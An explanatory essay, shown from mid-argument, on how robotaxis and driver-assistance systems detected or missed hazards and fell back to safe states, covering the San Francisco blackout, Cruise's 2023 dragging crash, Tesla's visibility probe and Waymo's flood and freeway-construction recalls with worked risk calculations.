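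Waymo said the trouble began at about 5 pm, 55 minutes before the suspension. The city's records contain earlier signs, including the car at the substation at 2:20 pm and calls to the hotline from about 3 pm. There had also been a warning six months earlier, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

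Detecting a surge across a fleet is much easier than detecting an unfamiliar scene from one car. Suppose the normal rate is 30 requests a minute, the rate in a blackout is 60, and the counts vary as they would for independent requests (a Poisson distribution). For a minute with N requests, the CUSUM test then adds

N × log 2 − 30

to its running sum. This averages −9.2 in normal conditions and +11.6 in the blackout. A threshold of 13.2 guarantees an average of at least a year between false alarms, and the sum reaches it after about two minutes, when the backlog is only 40 requests. After 55 minutes, the backlog would be 1,100. Concerts and storms would cause more false alarms than this calculation allows for, but an operator could accept some of them if the first response was only to call in more staff.

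Suspending the service is also a slow fallback, because cars still have to finish trips and find somewhere to park, and some must cross more dark signals on the way to the depot. This may be why the city's reports peaked after the suspension. Fallback-Safe MPC, the planning method that always keeps a safe fallback available, suggests that a company could begin to withdraw its cars while traffic is still moving and staff can still answer their requests for help.

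However, withdrawing robotaxis early leaves people without transport. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the regional rail system and Muni's light rail also had to cut service during the blackout. Some passengers who lost their robotaxi would have had few other ways home.

### Does a car waiting in traffic count as safe?

Smith sees the outage as evidence that SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition, which lets a vehicle stop anywhere, is too weak. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard for such stops.

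Earlier in 2025, Smith had applied this argument to Waymo's use of remote assistance. If a car keeps moving safely while it waits for a response, or reaches a minimal risk condition, Smith would class it as Level 4 on SAE's automation scale. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. A Level 3 system relies on a person to take over on request, and a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel.

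The definition applies when a trip cannot or should not continue, so a car waiting for confirmation arguably has not begun a fallback. It has paused during its trip, as it would at a stop sign, and more than 96% of the recorded stops ended with the car driving on. But this reading leaves another gap in the definition, because a car that may continue in 15 minutes could block an ambulance without having to meet any standard for where it stops.

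A strict rule that every car must leave the traffic lanes before stopping might force one with a failed sensor to keep driving without reliably detecting its surroundings. A better rule could allow an immediate stop after a serious fault but require a car that can still drive safely to clear the lane if it gets no answer within, say, two minutes. A car in gridlock might still be unable to clear the lane.

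California's regulators have moved closer to SAE's definition. The older state rules described a minimal risk condition as a "low-risk operating condition". The Department of Motor Vehicles' January 2026 draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), replaced this with a "stable, stopped condition" and again did not specify where the car should stop. Under the older wording, one could at least argue that a car blocking a fire engine was not in a low-risk condition. Smith notes that the term "minimal risk condition" may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would no longer imply that the risk is as low as possible.

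### Telling the whole fleet about a blackout

Waymo made two technical changes after the outage. Sudden increases in requests about dark signals now trigger an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars in such a region would not need to contact remote assistance about dark signals.

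The second change addresses the common cause directly by having the company make one decision about the blackout instead of each car sending its own request. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the region. For example, power might return to some streets first, or the marked area might include junctions whose signals never failed. The cars must therefore still check each signal themselves.

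The cars also have to recognise when a dark junction is no longer a four-way stop. Waymo reported that police had to direct traffic at some junctions during the outage. A car with permission to cross without asking could treat the officer as an ordinary pedestrian and drive on at the wrong moment. The blackout setting should stop the car from asking about the dark signal but still let it ask about people in the road.

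Both changes are specific to power cuts, but a flood or an earthquake could fill the same queue with different requests. An alert based on the total number of requests would cover more kinds of emergency, and a company could rehearse for these emergencies by sending simulated surges to its staff. According to SFCTA, Waymo also described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems, but declined to say when it would have more capacity.

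### What regulators have changed

The Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on the outage:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles electronically, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.
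- Remote assistants must meet standards for qualifications and training.
- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised.
- The department can limit a company's fleet size, area or speed, or the weather in which it operates.

The 30-second rule addresses the 53-minute call, but a prompt answer does not by itself get a stopped car moving. Telling a fleet to leave within two minutes helps little if the cars are in gridlock or waiting for a remote assistant. The department's announcement mentions no minimum number of remote assistants and no test of how companies handle a surge. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies applying for a new commercial permit to summarise the past year's immobilisations, which could reveal weak remote support before a service grows.

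San Francisco had asked the state to go further and require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on the location and duration of stops. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (4 September 2026) covers permits, airports and the disclosure of operating areas, but its list of issues does not include disaster planning.

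The state has also acted on other problems with Waymo's driving, most recently by ordering its cars off California's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Lurie called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo's cars were caught up in gridlock on the Fourth of July, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

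ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company and Lurie announced a pause from the Monday of Thanksgiving week because of a stormy forecast. Storms are usually forecast, so a company can take its cars off the road before they need help, but a substation fire or an earthquake comes without warning, and the cars then have to get off the road during the emergency.

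## Missed hazards and inadequate responses on public roads, 2023 to 2026

In the San Francisco blackout, the cars detected that they needed help and waited for it. In other failures since 2023, a car misread the scene, or detected a hazard but responded too weakly. Companies rarely publish their cars' internal data, so most of the evidence comes from recall filings and press reports. For a 2023 collision in San Francisco, however, the operator published a technical investigation.

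### Cruise: a fallback chosen on a wrong belief

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing Fifth Street at Market Street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, and Cruise published the results in January 2024 with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The failure went roughly like this:

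1. At the moment of impact, the software did not have an accurate position for the woman.
2. The car registered a collision. Its collision-detection system used the inaccurate position to work out what had happened, and concluded that something had struck the car's side.
3. For a collision of that kind, the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic rather than stay put.
4. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person.
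5. The car stopped before it had finished pulling over, because abnormal readings from a rear wheel triggered a separate fault check.

The car detected that something unusual had happened, but its response was wrong because it depended on the same perception that had just failed. Pulling over was the most dangerous option available with a person under the car. A designer could reasonably have made it the normal response to a minor collision, because it is usually safer than stopping in a lane.

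Under the earlier fallback rule, if blocking a lane for a few minutes is assigned a harm of 1 and dragging a person a harm of 10,000, the car should move only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. When the software has lost track of a pedestrian just before an impact, an estimate that low is hardly justified, however the software classified the collision. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

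The wheel readings were a cruder signal than the camera images, but they did not depend on recognising a person, which is a reason to give the fallback its own sources of information. A rule such as "after any impact near a recently seen pedestrian, stay still until a person has looked" would also have worked here, but cars following it would block more lanes after harmless bumps.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay stationary after such a collision. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be very unlikely to reveal a fault that rare. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits before the recall, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

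### Tesla: does the system know that it cannot see?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and needs a person to watch the road. In October 2024 the US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which cars using the system had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency asked whether the system can detect and respond appropriately to poor visibility.

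In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. An engineering analysis is the second stage of a US defect investigation and can lead to a recall, but it is not a finding of a defect. The agency was concerned that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras had lost visibility or warned the driver only just before the crash.

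Glare is dangerous because it can make a camera's output resemble that of a camera facing an empty road. Suppose there is a pedestrian ahead in one scene in 1,000, and the detector finds 99% of these pedestrians in clear air but only 30% in glare. When it detects nobody, the chance that someone is there is about 1 in 100,000 in clear air and 70 in 100,000 in glare. The planner therefore needs a separate estimate of how clear the camera's view is.

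The fallback in such a car is the driver, who needs time to take over, and at 65 mph the car travels 87 metres in three seconds. The glare may also be dazzling the driver, which is one reason to slow the car before prompting the driver to take over.

### The flooded road: a hazard noticed and a response too weak

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. This happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation because they may slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads, which could lead to a loss of control.

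Slowing down is a sensible first reaction to an uncertain hazard. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², a car needs 32 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 4.5 metres from 15 mph, so the slower car can examine the water from closer up and still stop at its edge. The missing step is to stop if the closer look does not resolve the uncertainty.

Slowing down alone is much less useful for deep water than for many other hazards. Collisions are much less severe at lower speeds, but deep water can stall or float a car even at walking pace, so entering impassable water slowly may be no better than entering it fast.

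The defect affected only higher-speed roads, where a stopped car is more likely to cause a crash. Waymo may have tuned the car to avoid stopping there and misjudged the trade-off between the dangers of stopping and of driving on. The filing leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank, so it neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy did not change how a car responds to water. NHTSA (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked Waymo for an amended report describing it. Waymo also suspended its Atlanta service because of floods, according to a related headline in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

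### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in the same month and lasted much longer. The dates up to June in this table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The figures for the autumn entries come from recall report 26E086, as cited by Rivers and Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
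|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
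| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes. |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed. |
| 11 November | A California order barring Waymo from the state's freeways takes effect. |
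| 17 November | News outlets report that Waymo has paused freeway driving nationwide. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. |

Waymo said the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closures. For the Bay Area, it said a car may have failed to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately" given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the problem was priority, a better detector would not correct it, because a car could have identified the cones correctly and still driven between them when its planner rated something else as worse.

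The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said it "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. That could fit a planner having difficulty handling several vehicles at once, but one passenger's impression isn't enough to establish which cause applied.

The cars also responded badly once inside the work zones. The recall report describes driving "at speed" in the zones, and Wilkins describes a car that accelerated through one in May with a couple on board while police chased it. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the 13 spring events.

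Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, as one would expect of a fleet that shares its software. A closure that confuses one car will probably confuse the next, so the company can respond to the first car's entry by closing that stretch to all the others. This could have helped on 18 May only if the cars were far enough apart, and the filing does not give their spacing.

### What the June remedy changed

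NHTSA's first version of the report, dated 17 June, lists little more than planned "software improvements" and operational protocols. The July version says that the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Waymo also added measures to identify planned construction zones in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car enters one.

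The word "may" means that the car now acts on suspicion. Slowing is a better response here than at the flood, because the danger to a road worker depends heavily on speed. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 84 metres to stop from 65 mph and 12.5 metres from 25 mph. On an open freeway, though, a false suspicion would put a slow car in front of fast traffic, so the threshold for slowing needs to be set as carefully as any other alarm threshold.

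The closures of October and November show that the remedy was insufficient. Measuring how much it helped would require the number of freeway miles, or preferably the number of closures the cars passed correctly, before and after the update. Waymo's fleet was also growing, and the two recalls' vehicle counts do not cleanly measure that growth, because the June recall covered only the fifth-generation system while this recall covers both the fifth and sixth.

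It takes a long time to show that an update has worked. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, there is an even chance of three days without an incident even if the update changes nothing. Two weeks without one would be reasonable evidence of some improvement. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by 90%, Waymo would need about 139 days without an incident. These figures assume that incidents are independent, but they come in clusters, so the real waiting times are longer.

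The cars failed at particular arrangements of cones, signs and merging traffic. Waymo could test an update faster in a simulator or on a closed track, but the test would help only if its designers included arrangements that cause trouble.

### California's order and the nationwide pause

The three entries on 9 November, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, came three days after the latest update. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles then judged Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working, despite the earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The department's order bars service and testing until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem.

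A separate incident that week contributed to the order. Highway patrol officers sometimes hold traffic back with a rolling roadblock. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that a patrol car does this by weaving slowly across all lanes with its lights on. A Waymo tried to get past one of these roadblocks, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked the way.

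The car, flashing lights and open road in that scene could all be familiar inputs to an object detector. A planner would normally overtake a slow vehicle with free space beside it, but here the right response depended on what the officer wanted. A driver can recognise a police manoeuvre without understanding it, and wait. Hogan had never seen a rolling roadblock before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind it.

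Before the nationwide pause, Waymo's cars used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. These were the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The November recall leaves the cars off freeways while Waymo works on a permanent remedy, which it still did not have on 30 November. (Some press accounts date the recall to 20 November, when Waymo announced it, but the company filed it the day before.)

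### Responses that end too soon

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Waymo had an earlier problem of this kind with school buses, which drivers must not pass while their red lights are flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus but started moving again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars had detected the hazard and correctly chosen to stop, but they ended the response too early.

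A planner that stops for an officer needs a rule for when to move again. If it releases the car two seconds after last seeing the officer, the car will start moving when a lorry blocks the view for four seconds, although nothing about the junction has changed. A longer timer makes this error less likely but keeps the car waiting longer after the officer has gone. It is safer to require positive evidence that the stop is over, such as a wave from the officer or a remote assistant's confirmation, and to treat the loss of sight as a reason for caution. The Cruise taxi also acted after losing track of a person who was still there.

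Waymo's school-bus fix may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 vehicles because most of the reported violations had occurred after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

### Restricting the ODD: a fallback for the whole fleet

After the flood and after each group of freeway events, Waymo or a regulator narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may drive. This is a fallback for the whole fleet, as slowing or stopping is for a single car. Reports of failures trigger it, rather than an uncertainty score, and it consists of changes to maps and service rules.

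Its main strength is that it does not depend on the component that failed. A car that can't recognise a coned-off lane can still follow a map that excludes freeways. The company can also apply the change quickly. All 3,791 vehicles had the flood restrictions on the day of the event, whereas the June freeway software did not reach every car until 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area events.

The restriction comes too late to prevent the first event, and often too late for the next few. One car entered a Phoenix construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April, before the review that led to restrictions. In the autumn, there were 11 incidents and a state ban before the nationwide pause. Changing the map takes hours at most, so most of the delay came from deciding that the events justified it. In making that decision, a company has to balance missed hazards against false alarms,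 as a monitor in a car does, but with far fewer data points.

Lifting a restriction is harder than imposing one. Waymo let its cars return to freeways after its April measures and again after the June software, and both times cars entered closed lanes. The April measures dealt with closures the company could learn about in advance, but the Bay Area cars drove between cones. A cautious operator could return in stages, for example with safety drivers first, then in daylight, then on a few routes that staff check for closures every evening.

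Because freeways have fixed locations and forecasts give some notice of floods, a company can restrict its service to avoid them. But a police officer can step into any junction at any time, and no restriction could rule that out without shutting down the taxi service. For such events, the company has to improve the car's own behaviour.

Keeping robotaxis off freeways moves their trips onto city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. Suppose a 10-mile freeway trip becomes a 12-mile city trip, and serious crashes occur 0.1 times per million miles on the freeway and 0.3 times in the city. A million trips would then involve 3.6 serious crashes instead of 1. With these invented figures, the ban reduces serious crashes only if the cars' mistakes at freeway closures would have caused more than 2.6 additional ones per million trips. This comparison doesn't account for the fact that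 passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but road workers can't choose whether one drives through their site.

### Waymo's safety record

Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, replacing the cars with human drivers because of these recalls could well make the roads more dangerous overall.

The crash record contains almost no information about closed lanes, however, and a fleet with a low average crash rate can still be unsafe in one rare setting. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the spring or autumn freeway events, so they did not change its crash rate. Counting each event as one entry, there were 24. If every entry carries the same independent chance of a collision, 24 entries without a collision are compatible with a chance as high as 12%. Several cars went into the same closure, so the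 entries were not independent and the evidence is even weaker.

Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, but usually one at a time and for different reasons. When thousands of cars share a software fault, a series of them can enter the same badly marked closure in one night.

### What the recall filings leave out

The US recall report form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in the flood report and in both versions of the June freeway report, including the one it submitted after installing the remedy. The chronology describes what the cars did, but not what uncertainty scores they computed, whether any score crossed a threshold, or whether a car requested remote assistance.

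"Failing to recognize the construction zone" could therefore describe several different faults. The car may have detected nothing wrong, in which case the model probably needs more examples of closures or a different kind of monitor. A score may have risen but stayed just below its threshold, in which case Waymo could have caught the event by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Or the score may have crossed the threshold and the planner may have given it too little weight. The reference to wrongly ranked hazards suggests that something like this last fault occurred in at least some of the Bay Area cars.

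The flood report is slightly more informative, because "potentially untraversable" implies that the software had a graded, or at least tentative, assessment of the water. But the report doesn't show whether the software assigned a 2% or a 90% chance to the water being impassable. At 2%, driving on slowly would suggest a poor estimate or a close trade-off between stopping and continuing, while at 90% it would suggest that the planner had no adequate response to a danger the software had already detected.

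Companies have reasons to keep uncertainty scores private, since the scores depend on each system's design, competitors could learn from them, and outsiders could not interpret a raw value such as 0.7. It would be more useful to disclose how the score in the ten seconds before the event compared with scores in ordinary driving. If it exceeded all but one in 10,000 normal readings, a monitor could have caught the event with few false alarms. If a tenth of normal readings were higher, a threshold low enough to catch the event would have caused too many false alarms, and the fix would have to come from a better model or a map.
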